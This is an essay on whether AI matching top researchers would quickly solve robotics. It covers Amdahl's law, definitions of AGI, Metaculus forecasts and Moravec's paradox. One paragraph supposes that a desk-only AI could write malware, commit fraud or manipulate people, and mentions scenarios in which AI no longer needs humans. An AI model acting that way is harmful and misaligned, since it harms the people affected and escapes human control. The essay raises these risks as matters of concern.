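# Would an AI that matches top human researchers quickly solve robotics?

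## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, including research. Older standards also included physical skill. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would both read Shakespeare and "grease a car". The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Many current definitions leave out physical skills. A common defence is that this hardly matters, because an AI that matched the best human researchers would soon design good robots, write their control software and get them built.

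Some versions of this claim are stronger than others. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says robotics "might quickly follow" once AI systems can design their own successors. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that "robots will proliferate" if AI can do the cognitive work humans do. A post on the newsletter Second Thoughts predicted very capable robots no more than a few years after AI becomes able to do the bulk of knowledge work. When a reader asked how plausible that was, the reply gave three reasons: robot software was already improving fast with the methods that had worked for language models, an AI good at knowledge work would speed up the software further "and possibly" the hardware, and investors would invest heavily as soon as the goal looked close. The reply conceded that all this was "handwaving".

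Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI matches top human researchers at cognitive work.
2. What mainly holds robotics back is cognitive work: better algorithms, designs and code.
3. More and faster research labour turns quickly into working robots.
4. Factories can build those robots in large numbers soon afterwards.
5. So it matters little that a definition of AGI leaves out physical skill.

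The argument assumes the AI's research ability, so someone who doubts that it will arrive soon can still ask what would follow. The other premises need separate support. A purely intellectual problem can still take years if each idea takes a week to test on a physical machine. Building a finished design can also mean a long wait for motors. Someone who gives each of premises 2 to 4 an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole chain only about a 51% chance.

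Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that most stories about rapidly self-improving AI include fast robotics progress, but none specifies which problems need solving. Identifying those problems requires some knowledge of what a robot is.

### Robots and their policies

A robot has sensors, actuators and a policy. The sensors are mostly cameras and devices that measure the angle of each joint, though some robots also have laser range-finders or a little touch sensing. Actuators are the parts that produce movement, typically electric motors with gearing. The policy is the program or trained network that turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators many times a second. When a robot lifts a mug, the policy uses the camera images to locate the handle, sends commands to the motors in the arm and fingers, and adjusts those commands as the joint sensors measure the movement.

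The oldest way to make a policy is to program it. An engineer specifies a path, and the arm repeats it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, calls this scripted motion and notes that it has dominated factories for decades, with great power, speed and precision. It works because the factory brings each part to the same spot. If a part is a few centimetres out of place, a purely scripted arm follows the same path and misses it.

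Imitation avoids some of that. People first guide the robot through a task by teleoperation (remote control, for example with a headset and hand controllers). The recordings pair camera images with the operator's movements, and engineers train a neural network to produce similar movements from similar images. A vision-language-action model takes both camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot movements. But training examples are scarce. Language models learned from the internet, and Fortune (2026) points out that no equivalent store of physical robot interactions exists. Deepak Pathak, whose company Skild sells software meant to run any robot, told the magazine that whoever deploys first will win, because robots in the field generate the data that improves the system. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the shortage itself is generally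 accepted.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. An engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. For a walking robot, it might add points for forward speed and deduct them for falls or jerky joint movements. The policy starts with roughly random movements, and training shifts it towards whatever raised the score. A physical robot would wear out long before it had practised enough, so engineers usually train the policy in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies can practise at once. They then load it onto the real robot, where it often performs worse. This drop in performance, called the sim-to-real gap, comes from small inaccuracies in the simulation, such as in friction, the give in a rubber fingertip or the lag in a motor. A standard remedy is to vary those quantities at random during training, so that the real robot falls within the range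 the policy was trained on. This approach works better for walking than for handling objects, because fingers, cloth and cable make contact in ways that are hard to simulate.

Much of the work in all three methods happens at a computer. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs over many steps with little or no human help. It can write the motion script, the training code, the reward function or parts of the simulator, but it cannot shorten the time a real gripper takes to close on a mug.

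### What "solving robotics" can mean

"Solving robotics" covers three achievements that people often treat as one: operating existing machines, designing better controllers and bodies, and producing capable robots in large numbers. Any of these can happen without the others. A laboratory might have one excellent robot hand that nobody can manufacture cheaply, and a factory might produce a million arms when nobody has a control policy that can handle a cluttered shelf.

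Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2026, after experiments in which its models programmed a robot to fetch a beach ball. It wrote that language models were far from having solved robotics. The models still struggled to move the ball precisely, and no task required them to develop a low-level actuation policy, which controls exactly how the joints move.

Even "operating existing machines" could mean succeeding in a demonstration or the harder task of working well in everyday use. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration can prove brittle in deployment. They judge robots on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is the ability to adapt to new conditions. A robot that folds a shirt on video might fail on all four in a laundry. To solve robotics in the sense the claim needs, an AI would have to get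 robots to meet all four standards over a wide range of work.

Two different arguments lead from a clever AI to useful robots. The operator argument is that a general AI could run existing robots directly, as a person runs a remote-controlled machine. Nobody would have to invent a new training method first, because the AI itself would control the robot. A commenter under the Inference Magazine essay wrote that, given a true intelligence explosion, "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics", since people get good at an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours. The researcher argument is that a general AI would do the research that produces better controllers and bodies. The resulting robots might then run on small, fast networks without general intelligence. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) includes both ideas. His "powerful AI" has no body, but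 it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and "in theory" could design robots for itself.

The two arguments can fail for different reasons. The operator argument mostly doesn't depend on the research premises (2 and 3 in the list above). It depends on whether the robots already on sale are good enough and whether a large model can react fast enough to control them. It also requires skill at operating robots, which an AI could lack even if it wrote excellent robotics papers. The researcher argument doesn't need good present-day hardware, since the AI would improve it, but it does need experiments, which take time. Both arguments need enough robots. Inference Magazine accepts that perfect software would let current hardware do some economically useful tasks, but denies that it would let the hardware do everything human workers do.

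### A speed limit on research

Robot research runs in cycles. Someone has an idea, writes the code or draws the part, builds it or loads it, tests it on a machine and studies the result. AI can speed up the thinking, the coding and the analysis. Call the physical share of the cycle s: the part that must wait for real objects to be made, moved or tested. If AI does the rest k times faster, a cycle that used to take one unit of time takes s + (1 − s)/k, so the whole goes faster by a factor of

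1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Suppose a ten-week cycle has five weeks at the desk and five in the workshop, so that s = 0.5, and that k = 100. The desk work shrinks from five weeks to about eight hours, but the workshop still takes five weeks, which is now 99% of the cycle. The speed-up is 1/0.505, or just under 2, and an infinitely fast AI would only bring it to exactly 2. Further gains in intelligence therefore do almost nothing unless they reduce the time spent in the workshop.

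Amodei supposes an AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Here is what those speeds give for different physical shares, with a made-up advance that would need twenty years at today's pace:

| Physical share s | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 100 | Limit as k grows | Twenty years of work at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 10 years |
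| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 2.2 years |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 5 months |

The limit can apply even to work that isn't physical. Anthropic reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the same limit in terms of money. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and progress is a kind of average over them. A parameter θ sets how much the weakest tasks lower the average, and θ = −1 is Amdahl's case. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that take a third of the budget, the simple formula, with s = 2/3, gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory moves the money it saves to the slow tasks. If those tasks take half the budget, he gets 4 where the simple formula gives 2. This eases the limit for robotics, since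 money buys more test robots and technicians, but it does not help when the delay is elapsed time. Ten times the budget will not finish a month-long wear test in three days.

Jones also finds that at θ = −1, AI cannot produce a tenfold acceleration, however capable it is, until it takes over about half of the research tasks humans now do. He expects enormous gains in fields that are nearly all cognitive work, like pure mathematics, and possibly modest gains in fields where experiments are a large share of the work. Nobody seems to have measured θ for robotics in this setting. Jones relies on an estimate of about −1 for the median field, which is based on variation in the people on research teams and includes no data on superhuman machines. Robotics plausibly spans both of his categories, with controller software closer to mathematics and new robot hands or muscles closer to the laboratory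 sciences.

Three things loosen the limit, and the most obvious is running tests in parallel. If a hundred robots try a hundred ideas at once, the physical part of the work also takes less time. In the example with s = 0.5 and k = 100, making that part ten times faster makes the whole about 18 times faster. This only works for tests that do not depend on each other. Amodei points out that many experiments must run in sequence, each building on the last, so a big project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

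Simulation moves tests from the workshop to the computer, which lowers s itself. How far that can go is the crux for Inference Magazine. It doubts that an AI could settle the arrangement of magnets in a robot shoulder entirely on a computer, trading off weight, durability and ease of manufacture. It argues that a simulation is an imperfect substitute for seeing how a touch sensor holds up after a month of intense use. That point about wear has aged better than the magazine's pessimism about simulated training, which rests partly on older technology. It took Google DeepMind's Genie 2, which kept a scene consistent for up to a minute, as a leading example.

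Better researchers also need fewer tests. They choose informative experiments and drop hopeless designs early, and an AI that had read every failure report in the field should be good at this. But Amodei gives a counterexample. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Over longer periods, he expects AI to find ways around most such obstacles. If he is right, s would fall over time, and progress would be much slower in the early years after AGI than in later ones.

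### How soon is "quickly"?

The last column of the table runs from five months to eighteen years, and people would use the word "quickly" for much of that range, so the conclusion about definitions depends on what they mean by it. If capable robots follow within months, defining AGI with or without physical skill gives almost the same date, and the omission is harmless. A lag of a few years would be short by the standards of industrial history, but long enough to matter to a government planning for job losses, since office workers would be affected well before electricians. If the lag is decades, the two definitions describe different events.

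Amodei's essay looks at the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and the Second Thoughts post said a few years at most. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has long criticised the hype in his field, observes that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, because businesses wait to see how others fare or dislike changing their habits. Those delays come from human organisations adopting tools at their own pace, and a large enough economic gain might shorten them. But robots also have to be built, and a robot population that doubles every year still needs ten years to grow a thousandfold.

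## AGI definitions that leave out physical skill

Someone may leave physical skill out of a definition of AGI simply to measure one thing at a time, in which case the omission tells us nothing about the AI's physical skill. Or they may expect capable robots to follow so soon after the AI that a separate test would add little. Only the second reason relies on the chain of premises from research ability to mass-produced robots, so it matters which reason is given for each of the main definitions.

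### Five definitions and their reasons

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not mention physical work. Plumbing and harvesting are economically valuable, so on a plain reading they count. An AI that works only through a computer would then qualify only if desk work made up most economically valuable work. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests in a footnote that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it shut down its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can drop a slow line of research and still think physical work is economically valuable.

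Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. They define a general system by its range of non-physical tasks. Most earlier definitions, they note, also focused on non-physical tasks, and physical abilities seemed to be lagging behind. They argue that physical skill makes a system more general but should not be a precondition for AGI. Their definition does not predict that robotics will follow once AGI is reached. If anything, the lag suggests that it may not, since leaving out physical skill makes the most difference when that skill is far behind. They also allow that an AI might need a body to acquire some of the world knowledge that cognitive tasks require, in which case developers would have to solve part of robotics before reaching AGI.

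Only one of the five definitions explicitly gives measurement as the reason for leaving out physical skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0 to 100% on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper excludes motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". It adds that the score does not directly predict automation, so it does not claim that a score of 100% would mean factories without workers.

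The line that *A Definition of AGI* draws between the mind and its equipment is less clear than it sounds. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the sixteen broad abilities in a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, including tactile abilities, kinesthetic abilities (the sense of one's own movement) and psychomotor abilities, such as coordination. McGrew co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so the team knew it was leaving these out. Coordination depends heavily on control, so two people with equally healthy hands can differ enormously at the piano. In a robot, much of that difference would be in the policy, the software that controls its movements. Hendrycks and colleagues do test how fast and accurately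 a system moves a mouse pointer, which is already a small motor skill.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework, includes motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", among the abilities expected of a generally intelligent system. Morris is a co-author, as is Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI and whose earlier definition covered only cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues leave touch out of this first version, although they note that it could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing. Including motor control may not much change which systems count as generally intelligent, though, because the framework groups it with writing, speech and computer use under "generation", one of ten faculties. If evaluators simply aggregate the tasks within each faculty, which Burnell and colleagues call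 the simplest approach, a system that writes and speaks superbly but cannot control a gripper might still beat most people on generation.

Amodei comes closest to the view that robots will follow. He suggests that his "powerful AI" might design its own robots, and he repeated the idea in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He does not give this as his reason for leaving physical skill out of his definition. He also expects humans to keep a relative or even absolute advantage in the physical world "for a significant time" after powerful AI arrives. This is more cautious than what people usually take from his phrase about a country of geniuses in a data centre.

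The fifth definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The post doesn't explain why the definition leaves out physical tasks, but the institute may have wanted to keep the subjects apart, since it asks its panel about robotics in a separate round.

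None of the five definitions gives the expected arrival of robots as a reason for leaving out physical skill. That expectation comes from arguments about what would happen after AGI, such as Binder's and the one in the Second Thoughts post. The definitions are not evidence that the people who wrote them think robotics will be easy.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many forecasters, has two questions about AGI, and only one of them involves a robot. Comparing the two forecasts appears to give an estimate of how long robotics will lag behind.

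The easier one began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and now refers to "weakly general AI". It requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

- a Turing test, in which the system must convince judges in conversation that it is human, at the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
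- 90% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

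The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also has four tests, but these only have to be within reach of "at least some humans". One is a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges who are instructed to ask difficult questions. Two others are a broad multiple-choice exam and a set of programming problems. In the fourth, a physical test, the system must use suitable actuators and written instructions to assemble a complex scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, and one successful demonstration is enough.

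On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The gap of a little over four years is not a forecast of the robotics delay, because the robot is only one of the differences between the two definitions. A two-hour conversation with hostile judges is also much harder than a Loebner contest, and some forecasters may expect AI to pass it later than it assembles the model car.

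The wording of the easier question could also push its date back. The enormous amount of web text used to train models probably contains more than ten SAT exams, so a model might have the ability for years without meeting the condition. Someone also has to demonstrate a qualifying system, or its developers have to state credibly that it qualifies. If these requirements account for much of the wait until 2028, the true delay for robotics is longer than four years.

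The gap between the two median dates can also differ from the median delay. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, weakly general AI arrives in 2027 and the system that can also build the model car arrives in 2036. In the second, the dates are 2029 and 2030, and in the third, 2035 and 2037. The median dates are 2029 and 2036, seven years apart, but the median delay is two years. Metaculus forecasters also don't have to answer both questions, so the two medians may come from different groups of people.

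The dates are not very steady either. In copies that the Longterm Wiki saved in 2026, the median for the harder question was April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 on 15 March, though the definition had not changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes no robotics test, yet its median expert put AGI at 2050, eighteen years after the Metaculus date for a system that must build a model car. (The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely.) The two forecasts came from different people, and doing better than nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation is much harder than passing three exams and assembling a kit. The choice of forecasters and the level of intellectual ability required can change the date much more than a robotics test does.

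### One system, several verdicts

Imagine a system that does every office job better than nine in ten professionals, at twice the cost of a human worker. It writes software, negotiates contracts and plans research projects that run for months. When someone connects it to a robot arm, it drops things. Whether this desk system counts as AGI depends on the definition:

| Definition | Is the desk system AGI? | What decides it |
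|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear | Whether desk work is "most" valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, at their "Expert" level | Only non-physical tasks count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably | It must also match an educated adult on abilities that few jobs need, such as keeping a musical beat |
| Amodei | Probably not | He requires ability beyond a Nobel Prize winner's and control of existing robots |
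| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes, once it is on sale | Only non-physical work counts, and the cost is within the limit |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Probably, formalities aside | All four tests take place on a screen |
| Metaculus, general | No | It cannot assemble the model car |

The definitions cannot be ranked from lenient to strict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by an organisation that gives career advice, calls the harder Metaculus definition too stringent because it includes robotics, but also not stringent enough because it has no test of long projects or new scientific insight. A system could chat for two hours, pass the exams and build the car, yet still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would exclude that system but include the desk system.

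Under any definition of AGI that ignores physical work, "AGI by 2030" and "most jobs gone by 2030" are different forecasts. If a system that could do only desk work arrived tomorrow, electricians would not face direct competition at first, and their position might even improve. Amodei argues that while AI does only 90% of a job, the people who do the remaining 10% become more productive and better paid. For an electrician, the AI could handle the quotes, the paperwork and some of the diagnosis, leaving more hours for wiring. But office workers who lose their jobs could retrain as electricians and push wages down.

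The limit on research speed described in the previous section also applies to production, and so to economic growth. If half the cost of a house goes on design, management, sales and other desk work, an AI that did all of it for free would halve the cost. Any further saving would have to come from better methods or robots on the building site.

Leaving out physical skill matters less for many of the risks. An AI that can only do desk work could still write malware, commit fraud or persuade people to do things for it. Amodei's definition includes ordering materials and giving directions to humans, neither of which requires a body. Anyone who waits until a robot can assemble a model car to worry about these risks will start too late. Robots are necessary in scenarios where an AI no longer needs people, because they would have to run the power stations and repair the chip plants.

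The definition of AGI can also affect when a commitment takes effect. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Neither Metaculus question uses OpenAI's definition, but their forecasts show how much the wording matters. As of October 2026, the July median for weakly general AI is less than two years away, while the median for the version that includes a robot is six years away. It is uncertain how much the charter still guides OpenAI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has published new principles with less emphasis on AGI.

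### The case for including physical skill

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, included a physical task in the five-part test for AGI he proposed in 2022. The tasks were understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. The cooking task is a variant of Wozniak's coffee test. Marcus defines AGI as flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen tests all of these qualities, because the cook has to find the tools, adjust to unfamiliar equipment and recover from mistakes. An AI company cannot train its model on the answers, as it can with a published exam. Cooking also belongs in the test because general intelligence is measured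 against human ability, and most adults can cook a meal.

Marcus did not require the cooking task, however. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he asked for success in at least three of the five tasks, so the desk system could pass by doing the other four. He also co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skill. These positions are compatible, because someone can regard cooking as good evidence of general intelligence without requiring it.

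Morris and colleagues reply that physical skill widens what a system can do but is not part of the minimum for AGI. Everyday judgements about people support them, since a mathematician who becomes paralysed does not stop being generally intelligent. More practically, 80,000 Hours points out that robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so it could be easier to build an AI that does remote jobs or helps with scientific research than one that meets a definition including physical skill. That is a good reason to leave physical skill out for someone who wants early warning of AI's effects on work and research.

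But the comparison with paralysis applies only to a system that lacks a body. If engineers connect the desk system to a robot that a human operator can use to make coffee, and the system still spills it, the problem is that the system lacks a skill almost every adult has, not that the hardware is inadequate. Under a definition meant to cover what people can do, that should probably count against the system. An AI that outperforms most lawyers could well lack this skill, because tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

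## Moravec's paradox and what it implies for AI-designed robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the paradox its best-known wording in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. In the 1970s he worked on a robot that steered by camera. Moravec (1998) recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that his computer took seconds just to touch every point of one image and hours to match the views from two eyes completely. Human vision does far more than that every tenth of a second.

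The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the lesson in 1994 as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) drew the same lesson from the history of life. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, but by his count people have farmed for only 19,000 years and written for less than 5,000. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move and sense its surroundings well enough to survive.

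The AI pioneer Allen Newell called the idea a myth in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), before it became known as Moravec's paradox.

### Why easy things might be hard

Part of Moravec's explanation is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but perhaps only 100,000 to improve abstract thought. Abstract thought may therefore be quite simple, and seem difficult only because people are still bad at it.

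The other part is that people cannot observe how they do the old things. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Easy Things Are Hard* that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Someone who knows long division can write out the steps for a programmer to code, but nobody can write out how they catch a falling cup. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) called reasoning programs superb for tasks that people can consciously explain and unwieldy for anything deeper.

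Moravec also estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. In *Rise of the Robots*, he scaled this up to about 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain, which weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Until 1990, the computers in robotics laboratories ran at about one million instructions a second. On this account, robots failed because their computers were far too slow.

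Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match the brain but still lacked some human or animal skills. Computers have now roughly reached that level. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, similar to one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use in bulk. Robots still cannot match a small child at handling unfamiliar objects, so slow computers cannot be the only reason they lag behind people. Moravec also counted only the computing needed to use a skill, and learning it takes far more.

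Erdil's version includes learning. He attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. The brain's connections hold around 100 terabytes of information, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, so it can specify only a general design and a way of learning. The brain has to learn its skills within a lifetime. At the speeds above, a billion seconds, or about thirty years, comes to between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. The largest AI systems already use more than that, and far more data, so wherever people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms.

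He expects the best of those algorithms to be in skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as sight and movement. Basic communication is old too, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the others of its species are bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent to qualify. AI can make up for a worse algorithm by training on more data than a person could ever see. This worked for language, but it is harder for robots because the relevant recordings are scarce.

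This also explains why the pattern surprises people. We tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest. Natural selection has left nearly everyone good at walking and handling things, so those tasks look easy. The best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones, which makes mathematics look hard.

Erdil concludes that AI will take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. If so, there will be a period in which AI can do research but cannot fix a sink. He calls this conclusion speculative, and it covers only the order of events, so it is consistent with a gap of eighteen months or thirty years.

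### A regularity that nobody has tested

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has ever tested it by sampling all tasks and comparing their difficulty for people with their difficulty for AI. Researchers instead remember the interesting cases. Nobody discusses the thousands of tasks that are easy for both, like playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that seem hard for both, like predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks are bound to show a strong pattern in which what is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the milder criticism that human and machine difficulty are not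 aligned.

Narayanan is right to doubt Moravec's paradox as a general law, and this weakens any forecast that ranks jobs by how hard people find them. But the question about robots requires only comparing AI's research skill with its physical skill, and the evidence there doesn't depend on which tasks researchers find interesting. Anthropic's models could program a robot to fetch a ball but struggled to move the ball precisely.

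His other criticism is that reasoning isn't easy for AI either. Programs did well at chess because chess has fixed rules and immediate feedback. In law or science, an AI cannot produce a million arguments and immediately learn which were good. That is a reason to doubt that an AI matching top researchers will arrive soon, but its arrival is a premise of the argument about robots. The point about feedback also applies to robotics, though, since practice on real machines is slow.

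Narayanan also warns against "false comfort" about robots. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) sharply improved machines' ability to recognise objects, and people stopped citing vision as an example. The ideas behind deep learning mostly dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they needed graphics chips, which researchers had only just begun to use for AI. Robotics could change just as suddenly.

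### Having a skill and finding out how to produce it

Moravec's paradox is about what machines can do, so it doesn't settle whether a brilliant AI could soon discover how to solve robotics. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. Vision researchers trained networks to recognise cats without any special insight into how their own brains do it. So an AI that can't pick up a mug without dropping it could still, in principle, invent the training method that produces a good robot hand.

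The evolutionary explanation is much weaker here. Its second part, that people cannot observe their own skills, is a serious obstacle to someone writing out the steps by hand but matters much less to someone designing a system that learns. Moravec quotes the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's rule of "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis", which means that building a circuit that does something is usually easier than explaining how an existing circuit does it. Moravec adds that trial and error is enough when insight fails.

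The age of a skill is also a poor measure of how long engineers need to reproduce it, because it reflects how long natural selection took, and natural selection cannot plan. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and advised Moravec, observed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) that design can reach some things evolution cannot. Moravec estimated that machines were growing more complex about 10 million times as fast as nervous systems had.

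Erdil's genome argument is mildly encouraging too. If a few hundred megabytes can specify a body and a brain that learns to use it, then what researchers need to find is fairly compact. But compact things can be very hard to find, as short proofs of old conjectures show. Moravec thought that devising the most efficient programs that exhibit human intelligence "might be superhumanly difficult". If so, an AI that only matched the best humans could not devise them, though a working robot may not need the most efficient program.

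Moravec's paradox is therefore a good reason to expect AI to acquire physical skill later than research skill, but only a weak reason to expect a long delay between the two.

### Human researchers have already tried

A better objection is that top roboticists already have human-level cognition, and they have worked for decades without producing a general-purpose robot. An AI that matches them would add to their number and work faster, but it would bring no new kind of ability. If the field has lacked something else, such as data, better hands or time on real machines, the extra researchers would soon be held up by the same shortage.

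Forecasts about robots have often been too optimistic. In the 1950s, experts expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. Moravec (2003) recalls in *Robots, After All* that in the 1960s, computers with cameras and mechanical arms took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black table, and did so unreliably. His own forecasts were also too optimistic. In 1988 he hoped that the small companies then selling security and cleaning robots would go on to make more capable ones, but they fizzled. In the late 1990s he expected human-sized robots by 2010 that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, and he thought 5,000 million instructions a second would be enough to run them. Personal computers passed that speed on schedule, but the robots did not appear.

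In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes an old disagreement with McCarthy about what AI was missing. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow. If McCarthy was right, AI that matches top researchers is exactly what robotics needs, but if Moravec was right, researchers of that caliber would still have had to wait for faster computers in the 1970s.

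Moravec has the better case for that period. A robot researcher in 1985 had about a thousandth of the computing power that the retina alone seemed to require. As computing power rose in the 1990s, robots improved. In 1995 an experimental car crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the time. But Moravec's explanation weakens the historical objection as much as it supports it. If nobody could have built a general robot on those computers, the failure would have happened however many clever people the field had. So we cannot learn from those decades what more researchers would achieve on fast enough computers.

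The failure of the 2010 forecast is more informative, because by Moravec's own figures computing was no longer the obstacle. It suggests that the field lacked something else, possibly ideas, training data or better machines. Of these, only ideas are purely a matter of research.

### What the record leaves out

Fewer researchers have worked on robotics than the phrase "decades of work" suggests. Moravec wrote in 1999 that only a few dozen small groups were pursuing mobile robots for everyday chores. The companies that had made such machines were struggling or gone, and about 10,000 robots were at work worldwide. According to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, an article about the paradox, robotics still had fewer people and less money than the rest of AI, and private companies tended to keep what they learned to themselves. Thousands of AI copies that shared every result would avoid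 that secrecy.

The difficulty contributed to the shortage, however. Investors stayed away because earlier robots had earned poor returns. A participant in an online discussion of that article guessed that experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at around $100,000, whereas a $2,000 laptop is enough for real software work. AIs doing robotics research would face the same prices.

Some past failures did result from a shortage of expertise. Moravec describes industrial robots of the late 1980s that could navigate by walls and doorways, as long as an expert tuned the software for each stretch of the route. The robots worked, he says, but "fizzled commercially" when buyers realised how expensive the tuning was and how rarely the experts were available. Although the robots would still have had no arms, a coding agent that could do the tuning overnight would have removed that obstacle.

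Other failures appeared only after long use on real floors. Customers sent back robots that ran perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec found that customers would tolerate a breakdown only after about six months. Engineers reached that reliability by repeatedly fixing the most common fault, which exposed a rarer one that took longer to show up. A hundred robots running at once could together log six months of operation in under two days, but each round of fixes would still have to wait for the one before.

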